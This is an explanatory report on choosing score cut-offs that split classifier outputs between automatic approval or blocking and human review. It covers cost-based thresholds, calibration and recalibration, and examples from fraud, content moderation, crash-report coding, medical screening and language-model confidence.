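# Choosing which AI classifier outputs are approved automatically and which go to human review

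## How a score divides cases between the machine and the analyst

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments, or prohibited and permitted photographs. Most classifiers compute a score, a number that rises with the evidence that a case belongs to one class rather than the other, and the organisation running the classifier decides what happens at each level of the score. Banks, social media platforms, statistical offices and hospitals use scores to divide work between software and people. The software acts alone on the clear cases, and analysts review some or all of the rest.

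Dividing cases by score is older than machine learning. In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* gave a rule for deciding by computer whether two records describe the same person. It classifies each pair as a link, a non-link, or a "possible link" that someone has to resolve by hand. Because manual work is expensive, the rule makes the possible-link group as small as the organisation's tolerated error rates allow. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a similar rule for medicine. A doctor withholds treatment when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treats at once when it is above a higher one, and orders a test in between, much as a fraud department sends uncertain cases to an analyst.

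### From a score to a decision

In what follows, a score is a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that a case is bad, meaning that the organisation would want to stop it. This reading is correct only if the scores are calibrated, so that one in ten cases scored 0.10 is bad, for example. Many commercial scores use a different scale. The payments company Stripe rates payments from 0 to 99, and its *Transaction risk prevention* puts "elevated" risk at 65 and "high" risk at 75 by default. These scores rank payments by risk, but a score of 75 need not mean a 75% chance of fraud.

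A cut-off is a score at which the handling of a case changes. With a single cut-off, the software blocks every case at or above it and approves every case below. Someone, often on a different team, chooses the cut-off after the classifier is built. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, notes that firms that buy a classifier also choose both the score that counts as a violation and the action that follows. Two platforms can therefore run the same classifier and treat the same post differently. An operating point is a particular choice of cut-offs, together with the performance that results.

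### An invented example

In this invented example, a company receives 10,000 cases a day, which could be payments. Its classifier assigns only six different scores, so the cases fall into six bands. Real scores are more or less continuous, but six bands make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Band | Cases a day | Score (probability that a case is bad) | Bad cases | Good cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
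| A | 7,000 | 0.001 | 7 | 6,993 |
| B | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 1,980 |
| C | 600 | 0.10 | 60 | 540 |
| D | 250 | 0.40 | 100 | 150 |
| E | 100 | 0.85 | 85 | 15 |
| F | 50 | 0.98 | 49 | 1 |
| All | 10,000 | | 321 | 9,679 |

Approving a bad case costs the company $1,000. Blocking a good one costs $500 in lost business and customer annoyance. Each review costs $20 of an analyst's time, and the analysts can review 400 cases a day. The counts of bad cases are averages, calculated by multiplying the number of cases by the score, so the true count on any given day will differ a little.

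Until this report discusses the reviewers themselves, it assumes that the analysts in the example make no mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) deliberately makes the same simplifying assumption, because reviewer error would obscure the effect of the cut-offs alone.

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are bad, here 321 in 10,000, or 3.21%. When prevalence is this low, the percentage of correct decisions is a nearly useless measure, because a company that approved everything would be right 96.79% of the time and stop no fraud.

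### What one cut-off gets wrong

With a single cut-off at 0.50, the software blocks the 150 cases in bands E and F and approves the other 9,850. This produces 187 false approvals, which are the bad cases in bands A to D, and 16 false blocks, which are the good cases in bands E and F. In technical papers, "bad" is the positive class, so a false approval is called a false negative and a false block is called a false positive.

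Recall is the share of all bad cases that the system stops, here 134 of 321, or 0.42. Precision is the share of stopped cases that are bad, here 134 of 150, or 0.89. This company seldom stops an honest customer, but it misses more than half of the fraud. At the prices above, its mistakes cost $195,000 a day, nearly all of it from false approvals.

Lowering the cut-off to 0.20 adds band D to the blocked cases. Recall rises to 0.73, but precision falls to 0.59 because 166 good cases are now blocked. Stripe likewise warns its customers that blocking more transactions lets less fraud through but produces more false positives. The daily cost drops only to $170,000, because band D holds 100 bad cases and 150 good ones, and with one cut-off the company must either approve them all or block them all.

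Measuring precision in a live system requires checking a sample of the cases it stopped, while measuring recall requires a sample that also includes cases it let through. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, measured both for the default moderation of the social network Bluesky, which mixes automatic and manual labels. They checked 1,000 posts that carried a harm label and judged 837 of them harmful, a precision of 83.7%. Then they read 1,000 posts drawn at random and found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 22.2%. With only 27 harmful posts in the sample, the true recall could easily be half or nearly double that figure, but it would still be far below the precision.

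### Two cut-offs and the review band

The remedy for band D is to let a person look. That takes two cut-offs, a lower one *L* and an upper one *U*:

- if the score is below *L*, the software approves the case;
- if the score is at least *L* but below *U*, the case goes to an analyst;
- if the score is *U* or higher, the software blocks the case.

The scores from *L* up to *U* form the review band. Gleicher, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Trinary Tools for Continuously Valued Binary Classifiers*, call a classifier with such a band "trinary", since it can answer positive, negative or unsure. This arrangement seems to be normal in finance. Deng (2026) writes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that financial institutions rarely use a single threshold to turn a fraud score into a decision.

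Each kind of mistake now has only one place to occur. False approvals arise below *L* and false blocks at or above *U*, while the review band, with perfect analysts, produces neither. Muric and Minton write the expected numbers as sums over the individual cases. If case *i* has a calibrated score $p_i$, then

$$\text{false approvals}=\sum_{p_i<L}p_i,\qquad \text{false blocks}=\sum_{p_i\ge U}(1-p_i),$$

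and the analysts' workload is simply the number of cases with $L\le p_i<U$.

With *L* = 0.20 and *U* = 0.90, the software approves the 9,600 cases in bands A to C and blocks the 50 in band F. Analysts receive the 350 cases in bands D and E, which is within their limit of 400. There are 87 false approvals, and false blocks fall from 166 with the single cut-off at 0.20 to 1. Recall is still 0.73 because the same 234 bad cases are stopped. The daily cost is $94,500, including $7,000 for the analysts. These two cut-offs are round numbers chosen for convenience, and better ones can be calculated from the costs of errors and review.

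The review band, from 0.20 to 0.90, covers 70% of the scale but only 3.5% of the cases. That share is specific to this classifier and this stream of payments. Muric and Minton stress that the outcome depends on how the scores are distributed as well as on where the cut-offs lie. If band D doubled to 500 cases during a bad week, the same two cut-offs would send 600 cases to analysts who can read 400.

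There is also more than one valid way to calculate an error rate for an automated decision, so any published rate should state its denominator. Deng divides by the number of cases that received a given action. The software approved 9,600 cases, of which 87 were bad, so the error rate is 0.9%. Fellegi and Sunter divide by the number of cases that were actually bad or actually good. The software approved 87 of the 321 bad cases, so by their method the rate is 27%. Both rates describe the same 87 payments. For blocking, Deng's method gives the larger figure, because the single false block is 2% of the automatic blocks but about 0.01% of the good cases.

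### Automating one side or both

An organisation can automate one end of the scale or both. With approve-only automation, the software approves low-scoring cases and a person decides the rest, so the software never blocks anyone on its own. With block-only automation, the software blocks high-scoring cases and a person decides the rest. The rule with *L* and *U* automates both ends. In Deng's framework, the choice can change from one period to the next. If recent human checks do not support one of the automatic actions, that action is switched off and its cases go back to the analysts.

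*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the different variants require of a classifier in moderation queues at Google. Pre-filtering, the paper's term for removing harmless posts before a person sees them, needs high recall, or violations will be removed too. It also has to recognise a good share of the harmless posts as harmless, or it saves no work. Rapid escalation, which acts on apparent violations without waiting for a person, needs high precision. Software that takes over a whole queue needs both high recall and high precision, ideally higher than the human raters achieve.

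Approve-only and block-only automation also save very different amounts of labour. In the invented company, automatically approving bands A to C leaves exactly 400 cases for the analysts, a full day's work, with 87 false approvals and no false blocks. Automatically blocking only band F leaves 9,950 cases, about 25 times what the analysts can read in a day. Wherever bad cases are rare, most cases have low scores, so blocking the few with the highest scores barely reduces the analysts' work. The advantage of automatic blocking is speed, which matters when a post is dangerous or a payment is about to leave the bank.

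For that reason, block-only automation on a large platform usually, in effect, approves posts too. Under the published rules that Singh and colleagues examined, an image on Bluesky receives a self-harm label when an outside classifier scores it at 0.96 or more for that category. Nobody reviews all the images that score lower. Moderators mostly see what users report or what another process flags, and the rest stays online without a label, even though no one decided that 0.95 was a safe score for approval.

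### Where such systems run

In payments, Stripe blocks high-risk charges by default and allows elevated-risk ones, which merchants on some plans can examine in a review queue. Stripe may be moving away from fixed cut-offs. Its *Fraud prevention rules* marks the old rule for blocking the highest risk level as deprecated and points merchants to thresholds that adjust automatically.

Statistical offices use scores when turning written answers into standard codes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does this for workplace injury reports. Its *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* describes an approve-only design, in which the software assigns a code if the model's confidence exceeds a set threshold. The model assigned about 92% of the codes for 2021–22. That share fell to 81% for 2023, when BLS adopted a new version of its classification that the old training data did not fully fit.

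Content moderation is becoming more automated. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a gradual change to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems consistently beat existing ones in tests. Under this plan, people will still make the most complex and consequential decisions.

In medical screening, most of the interest is in the low end of the score range, because most people screened are healthy. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, study where to set a "rule-out" threshold for mammograms, below which no radiologist would read the image. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that software triaged an average of 42.3% of images on its own across the published studies, but the figure ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%,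 depending largely on who was being screened. The mammography product in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* uses both ends of the score range. It can, for example, label half of all examinations negative and the most suspicious 1% positive, leaving the rest "unclassified" for radiologists.

People can sometimes overrule a label of this kind. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a programme in which software tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal, but radiologists could still disagree. In the group where radiologists used the software, 8,032 examinations tagged as normal went on to a consensus conference, and 20 of them led to a diagnosis of breast cancer. If the tag had counted as an automatic approval, no one would have looked at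 those images.

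## Whether a score can be read as a probability

With cut-offs at 0.20 and 0.90, the invented company automatically approves all 2,000 of its band B cases every day, because their score is 0.01. If the score is an accurate probability, 20 of them are bad. If 3% of them are actually bad, the company approves 60 bad cases a day, 40 more than it expects, and its daily cost is $134,500 rather than $94,500. The scores are the same either way, and no analyst sees the approved cases.

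The error also changes what the company should do. At 1%, approving a band B case costs $10 on average, half the price of a review. At 3%, it costs $30, and a $20 review would be the better choice if the analysts had time for it.

Even so, the classifier puts the bands in the right order, since 3% lies between band A's 0.1% and band C's 10%. Ranking well (often called discrimination) means giving bad cases higher scores than good ones. Calibration means that the scores match the frequency of bad cases. A classifier can have either without the other. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns every case the same overall rate. For the company, that forecast would give all 10,000 cases a score of 0.0321, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which ones to review.

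### Measuring calibration

Every measure of calibration compares scores with outcomes, so it needs labelled cases, whose true class someone has established. The simplest tool is the reliability diagram, which groups cases by score and plots the share that are bad in each group against the group's average score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. In the company's diagram, five bands would lie on the diagonal and band B would sit above it, at 0.03 instead of 0.01. That gap would be almost invisible on axes running evenly from 0 to 1, but logarithmic axes would show it. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses logarithmic axes to study rare events in crash reports.

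Small samples of labeled cases can mislead. Among 100 randomly chosen band B cases, an analyst would expect about one bad case if the score were right and about three if it were wrong, but chance could easily produce either count in both situations. Among 1,000 cases, the analyst would expect about 10 or about 30, and chance is unlikely to account for a gap that large.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by the size of each group:

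$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_k-\bar y_k\bigr|.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of cases in group *k*, $N$ the number of all cases, $\bar p_k$ the group's average score and $\bar y_k$ the share that are bad. The company's ECE is only 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, but the gap between scores and outcomes costs it $40,000 a day. ECE treats a gap of two percentage points the same everywhere on the scale, but at the low end such a gap can triple the number of bad cases approved. ECE also depends on how the analyst divides the cases into groups, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

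The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a bad case as 1 and a good one as 0:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. But the score depends on how well the forecasts separate bad cases from good ones as well as on calibration, and separation usually has the larger effect. With band B at 3%, the company's Brier score is 0.01937. Correcting the band's score to 0.03 would improve it only to 0.01929.

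### Correcting scores with labelled cases

Recalibration replaces each score with a better estimate learned from labelled cases. Logistic scaling, which John Platt introduced in 2000, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, and converts a score *p* into

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,\log(p/(1-p)))}}.$$

Changing *a* moves all the scores up or down. A *b* above 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1, and a *b* below 1 pulls them towards the middle. Temperature scaling, common for neural networks, is the same formula with *a* fixed at zero.

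Isotonic regression assumes less than logistic scaling about how scores relate to probabilities. It fits the labels as closely as possible with a function that never decreases as the score rises, usually a step function. It could correct the company's scores by changing 0.01 to 0.03 and leaving the other five unchanged. Logistic scaling couldn't make this correction because its two parameters adjust all the scores together. But because isotonic regression is more flexible, its steps reflect chance variation when the labels include few bad cases.

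An accurate classifier may still need recalibration. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with showing in 2017 that accurate modern classifiers can be poorly calibrated.

### What each way of setting cut-offs needs

Neither method of recalibration reverses the order of two cases, so neither makes a classifier better at telling good cases from bad ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. After recalibration, the company would know that 3% of band B is bad, but the 60 bad cases would be just as hard to find among the 2,000.

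An organisation that sets cut-offs from costs needs calibrated scores, because it multiplies each probability by a cost, but it does not need them to be calibrated at every score. Flores and colleagues point out that cases scored above the cut-off only need a true risk above it, and cases scored below only need a true risk below it. For example, if 0.2% of band A were bad instead of 0.1%, approving it would cost $2 a case and would still be the cheapest choice.

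A company that sets cut-offs from its review capacity doesn't always need probabilities. If analysts take the 400 highest-scoring cases each day, only the order of the scores matters. But if the software also blocks the cases at the top, the company needs probabilities to compare what a review saves in band E with what it saves in band C.

Whether an organisation with a target error rate needs calibrated scores depends on how it estimates that rate. If it measures the rate on a representative labelled sample, the scores only need to rank outputs well. If it predicts the rate by adding up scores, as in Muric and Minton's formulas, the scores must be calibrated across the whole range in which it approves outputs automatically.

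Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show that a score that ranks errors better can still lead to higher costs. Their classifier predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. A missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm 3 and an expert's review 1. A second model, trained to predict the classifier's errors, ranked them slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But using the second model to choose days for review cost 0.567 units a day, against 0.416 using confidence. It sent 44% of days to review, against 31%. At these costs, a day predicted safe is worth reviewing once its risk of error passes 1%, and the second model had only 1,195 days from which to learn such small risks.

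The same study also tested a deliberately overconfident classifier. Relying on its raw confidence cost 1.478 units a day, and using the second model reduced that to 0.566. Further comparisons suggested that such gains came mostly from recalibration, not from the extra information the second model used. These results come from one river and a simulated reviewer who never makes mistakes.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that published studies report how well a model ranks cases more often than they report its calibration, even though miscalibrated scores lead to systematic over- or undertreatment.

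### An audit of crash reports

Rafe and Das used a model called Jev to code the short narratives that Texas police officers write after a crash. These narratives often include details that the form's coded fields leave out, such as a driver falling asleep. Jev, a commercial product that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, generates no text and returns a probability for each answer that the user has defined. It coded 195,857 narratives on 27 questions for $30.22. Sixteen of the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether a driver had been drinking.

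To check the probabilities, three coders with graduate training in transport safety read 400 of the narratives. They used the same written criteria as the model, without seeing its answers or each other's. Because a simple random sample would have contained very few mid-range scores, the researchers chose narratives to cover the whole scale and then weighted the results to represent the full population. After excluding disputed and unclear answers, the researchers had 2,416 judgments.

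Jev's scores ranked cases well but were not calibrated. Its average predicted probability of a crash was 4.8%, while the true share was 2.7%, so adding up its scores to count crashes would have given a total about 80% too high. It also overestimated the probability in the middle of the scale. A score of 0.50 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.31, and a score of 0.90 to about 0.94, based on the coefficients that Rafe and Das report.

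The researchers then fitted the recalibration on half of the narratives and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 50 different splits. Calibration error fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069 with either logistic scaling or isotonic regression. Calibration improved in ten of the eleven categories that had enough positive labels for their own correction. In the other category, vehicle defects, the error rose slightly from 0.0324 to 0.0339. The labelling took each coder only about 3.4 hours at the median pace, and an agency could apply the resulting correction to millions of records.

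One fault came from the output format. Jev returns probabilities to two decimal places, and in 2.4 million answers it never returned zero, so its lowest score is in effect 0.01. If the true share of records in a category, ρ, is below 0.01, the average score must exceed ρ, and the calibration error is at least 0.01 − ρ however good the model is. Going by the police's coded fields, this applied to drugs, phone use, wrong-way driving and medical episodes, with minimum errors from 0.0046 to 0.0057. Pregnancy was even rarer. Jev scored only 0.12% of narratives above 0.5, but its average score was 1.18%, and four-fifths of that average came from narratives scored 0.01.

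The invented company would have the same trouble with a two-decimal classifier. Band A's score would become 0.01, the same as band B's. The scores would then predict 90 bad cases among these 9,000, where the original table has 27. Recalibration could correct the total by turning 0.01 into 0.003, but could not separate the two bands again.

### Calibration by model and by task

Rafe and Das also gave the 400 narratives to two leading language models and asked each to state a probability. The table compares all three models on the human labels. F1 measures accuracy by combining precision and recall. A slope of 1 means the scores are neither too moderate nor too extreme.

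| Model | F1 | Calibration error | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 1.63 | 0.0045 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 2.55 | 0.0025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.98 | 0.0056 |

Among the three models, calibration error was highest for the most accurate and lowest for the least accurate. The Brier score ranks them in the reverse order because it also reflects how well the scores separate cases with different outcomes. A buyer who wanted to use the scores directly as probabilities would choose GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer able to recalibrate them first would probably do better with Claude Fable 5.1.

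A single model's calibration also varies between tasks. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev on 37 datasets and found its choice probabilities well calibrated overall. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured a calibration error of 0.007 when Jev sorted requests to a digital assistant and 0.279 when it classified hate speech. On the hate-speech data, Jev gave 45.5% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 67.4% of those answers were correct. A vendor's statement that its scores are calibrated is therefore weak evidence that they will be calibrated on a moderation team's own queue.

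### How many flagged records a person must read

Rafe and Das wanted to tell a road-safety office how much human review each category needs. The usual method sets a limit on the error rate, say 5%, and sends the least certain cases to a person until the error rate among the rest is within that limit. For rare categories, this method requires no review, because a system that flags nothing is already within the limit. In the crash data, all nine categories with a matching coded field met the 5% limit without any review.

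The researchers therefore defined the review budget over flagged records only, those with a probability above 0.5. They ranked these by score and accepted as many as possible from the top while keeping precision at the target. The budget is the share left for a person to read:

$$H(\pi^*)=1-\max\{\,c(t):\pi(t)\ge\pi^*\,\},$$

where $c(t)$ is the share of flagged records scored *t* or higher, $\pi(t)$ is their precision and $\pi^*$ is the target. The company flags the 150 cases in bands E and F. Accepting both bands gives a precision of 89.3%, just short of a 90% target, while accepting band F alone gives 98%. Cases with the same score cannot be split, so analysts must read all 100 cases in band E, and the budget is 67%.

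The budgets for a precision of 90% depended heavily on what counted as the truth.

| Category | Flagged narratives a year (rounded) | Share to read, by coded fields | Share to read, by human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-way driving | 8,000 | 100% | 72% |
| Unbelted occupant | 3,300 | 100% | 64% |
| Driver's medical episode | 5,900 | 100% | 14% |
| Alcohol | 20,300 | 100% | 5% |
| Animal on the road | 11,200 | 7% | 0% |
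| Drugs | 3,100 | 100% | 0% |

The coded fields omit many factors that the officers describe in their narratives, so a correct flag often counts as an error. The human labels are a better guide, but there are few of them, and the unbelted figure rests on only five positive labels. The budget across all 16 categories was only 0.8% of flagged records, but this combined figure hides the difference between wrong-way driving and drugs. The budget would rise to 6.9% if all the judgments the researchers excluded as unclear or disputed were model errors.

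Rafe and Das's formula for converting a precision target into a review workload does not need calibrated scores, although they present calibration as a condition. Once the flagged set is fixed, the formula uses the scores only to rank the flags and calculates precision from human labels. The resulting review budget also doesn't account for cases the model failed to flag. For vehicle defects, the budget was zero because 96% of flags were correct, yet the model missed 46% of the narratives that described a defect.

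### Confidence figures from language models

Any language model will state a confidence if asked, so it can be used as a classifier with scores, but in many models these scores cluster near the maximum. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. Recalibration cannot fix such scores, because no cut-off can separate cases that have the same score. The information may still exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated signals of accuracy in models' internal activity, and these were almost unrelated to the confidence that the models stated.

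Larger models do better, though unevenly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question.

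Newer models can still be badly overconfident. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 medical exam questions. It stated a probability of at least 0.9 for 93.2% of its answers, and 85.9% of those were correct. Of its answers at 0.8 to 0.9, only 41.1% were correct. Jev was much better calibrated on the same questions, with a calibration error of 0.063 against GPT-6 Sol's 0.146, but this gave it no advantage in choosing which answers to accept. Each model was right about 94% of the time on the half of its answers it was most confident in. GPT-6 Sol's scores were therefore still usable for ranking answers, as long as the cut-off was set from labelled answers and a score of 0.9 was not read as a 90% chance of being correct.

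The largest gap between stated probability and success rate comes from research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 61.7%, and its success rate was 10.3%. Part of the gap may come from the selection, since estimates that are too high by chance are more likely to pass the 50% cutoff. This seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

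### When the share of bad cases changes

Calibrated scores can become miscalibrated even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose fraud at the invented company triples, from 321 to 963 cases a day, while honest business stays the same and the new frauds look like the old ones. Each kind of case gets the same score as before, but 60 of the 2,040 cases in band B are now bad (2.9%), and the share of bad cases in band C rises from 10% to 25%. If the cut-offs stay the same, the company approves 261 bad cases a day instead of 87. The review band grows from 350 cases a day to 720, far above the analysts' capacity of 400.

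If only the mix has changed, a formula restores calibration. Flores and colleagues give a version of it that multiplies the odds in each score by the change in the overall odds of a bad case. If those odds have risen by a factor *r*, then

$$p'=\frac{r\,p}{r\,p+1-p}.$$

With *r* = 3, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25, which is above the lower cut-off of 0.20. The formula fails when the cases themselves look different. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a test of classifiers for mass-shooting risk, applied this kind of correction to data from a new source, using the true class shares. The classifiers still identified none of the highest-risk cases, because their scores on the new data held no useful information.

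Iqbal and colleagues resampled five public datasets to measure the effect of a change in the mix of classes. Their motivating example is a bank that sends a customer's message to a person whenever the model is less than 90% confident. An outage then raises complaints from 10% of messages to 40%. Moderate changes did little harm on average. With the cut-off chosen to automate 80% of cases, Jev's error rate on the automated cases rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial news and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question types. Stronger changes raised its calibration error by about 2.5 percentage points on hate speech and question types. These averages are only mildly reassuring for fraud, because none of the datasets pairs one very rare class with one very common one. In the company's case, false approvals tripled when fraud tripled.

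Corrections helped far more when they used labelled cases. On hate speech with a changed mix of cases, adjusting Jev's scores with unlabelled data lowered their calibration error only from 0.271 to 0.254, while a method that also used labelled cases lowered it to 0.071. The labelled cases came from before the change, so most of that gain came from repairing errors that already existed. In 31 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, the changed mix increased calibration error more for temperature-scaled scores than for raw scores. Rafe and Das also warn that their corrections for Texas would fail in a state where the events are more or less common, and they advise each agency to refit the corrections on its own labels.

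## Setting cut-offs from the costs of errors and review

With calibrated scores, an organisation can calculate both cut-offs from the costs of a false approval, a false block and a review. The method goes back to C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who was working in 1957 on machines that read printed characters. Poor printing and electronic noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow's design let the machine "reject" a character, which in this literature means withholding a decision, not blocking the case. In a second paper, written at IBM and published in 1970, Chow suggested sending rejected characters for a rescan or for "manual inspection". Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

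Under Chow's rule, the machine names the most probable character if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects it. No other rule rejects fewer characters at the same error rate, provided the probabilities are correct. But Chow points out that rejects usually outnumber the errors they prevent, because the machine also rejects some characters it would have read correctly. For example, if it rejects ten characters that it is 70% sure of, it avoids about three errors and loses about seven correct readings.

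Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the costs of errors and review. For two classes, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, have the machine reject a case when the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* is below a threshold. The relative costs of an error and a rejection determine the best threshold. According to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), if an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the machine should reject a case whenever its highest class probability is at most 1 − *c*. The cost *c* can differ from case to case.

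This version treats all errors as equally serious, so the review band is symmetric around 0.5. At the invented company, however, a false approval costs $1,000 and a false block $500. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in a form that covers unequal costs. A case goes to human review when the expected loss from the best automatic decision is greater than the cost of review.

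### The two cut-offs, step by step

Let *a* be the cost of a false approval, *b* the cost of a false block and *c* the cost of a review. Approving a case with score *p* costs *pa* on average, because the approval is a mistake with probability *p*. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*b*. A review costs *c* whatever the score, as long as the analysts make no mistakes. Review is therefore cheaper than approval when

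$$p\,a>c,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{c}{a},$$

and cheaper than blocking when

$$(1-p)\,b>c,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p<1-\frac{c}{b}.$$

For the company, the lower cut-off is 20/1,000 = 0.02 and the upper one is 1 − 20/500 = 0.96. The next table gives the average cost per case of each action in each band.

| Band | Score | Approve | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | $1 | $499.50 | $20 | Approve |
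| B | 0.01 | $10 | $495 | $20 | Approve |
| C | 0.10 | $100 | $450 | $20 | Review |
| D | 0.40 | $400 | $300 | $20 | Review |
| E | 0.85 | $850 | $75 | $20 | Review |
| F | 0.98 | $980 | $10 | $20 | Block |

Analysts review bands C, D and E, which total 950 cases a day. The software makes 27 false approvals and 1 false block, and recall rises to 0.92. The daily cost is $46,500, including $19,000 for reviews, compared with $94,500 for the round-number cut-offs of 0.20 and 0.90. The company cannot use these cut-offs because its analysts can read only 400 cases a day, but the calculation shows what additional analysts would be worth.

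With a lower cut-off of 0.02, a payment scored 0.03 goes to review even though it is 97% likely to be honest. Approving it automatically would carry a 3% chance of losing $1,000, an average loss of $30, while reviewing it costs $20.

Yu and colleagues derive the same pair of cut-offs for their river forecasts. Their costs give a limit of 1% for a day predicted safe and 33.3% for a day predicted too warm. The second limit is higher because a false alarm costs only three times as much as a review. The review band therefore runs from *p* = 0.01 to *p* = 0.667. A single limit on confidence can't produce this band, because the forecaster has to be 99% sure to call a day safe without review but only 67% sure to call it too warm.

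### When a review is not worth its price

Without any analysts, the company would have to approve or block every case. The two actions cost the same when *pa* = (1 − *p*)*b*, so approval gives way to blocking at

$$p=\frac{b}{a+b}=\frac{500}{1{,}500}=\frac13.$$

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses the same formula for its automatic baseline. None of the company's cases score between the formula's cut-off and the earlier single cut-off of 0.20, so both give the same decisions and the same daily cost of $170,000.

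A score of one third is also where an automatic decision is most expensive, at $333 whichever way it goes. If a review cost more than that, no case would be worth reviewing and the band would disappear. In general, the band exists only if

$$c<\frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

When both errors cost 1, the limit is 1/2. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) reports that research on fixed rejection costs assumes that a rejection costs between 0 and 1/2, and this limit explains that assumption.

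*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* instead assumes that a separate method has already chosen which cases to refer, and derives the highest review price at which referring them still costs less than using the best single cut-off. For the company's 950 cases, that price is $150 a case, because mistakes in bands C, D and E would cost $142,500 a day without review.

Relying on an average like this can lead to too much review. If a review cost $120, reviewing all three bands would still save $28,500 a day compared with no review. But approving a band C case costs only $100 and blocking a band E case only $75, so reviewing those cases would lose money. Reviewing only band D would save $45,000 a day.

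Review can cost more than it saves, as Yu and colleagues' results illustrate. With a cut-off tuned to the costs and no review, their forecaster cost 0.596 units a day. Chow's rule lowered that to 0.416. Two hand-made rules for choosing days to review did worse than no review: one sent 55.1% of days to the expert and cost 0.814, and the other sent 74.8% and cost 1.244. The second rule caught 93.2% of the classifier's errors, the highest share of any rule they tried, but it required so many reviews, and many of the errors it caught would have cost little. The prices in this study are illustrative, so the ranking of the rules matters more than the amounts.

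### Why one confidence cut-off does not suit every field

Many systems make several decisions about one document. Software that reads invoices, for example, extracts the supplier, date, tax and total, each with its own confidence. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, works out when a person should check a field, allowing for reviewers who leave some errors uncorrected.

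Let *q* be the probability that the extracted value is correct, $\ell$ the cost of an error, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the probability that the field is still wrong after review. Accepting the value costs $(1-q)\ell$ on average, and reviewing it costs $c+r\ell$. Review is the cheaper choice when

$$q<1-r-\frac{c}{\ell}.$$

With perfect reviewers, *r* is zero and the condition reduces to the company's. Approving a payment is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and a mistake costs $1,000, so the company should review a payment when 1 − *p* is below 0.98, which is the same as when *p* is above the cut-off of 0.02.

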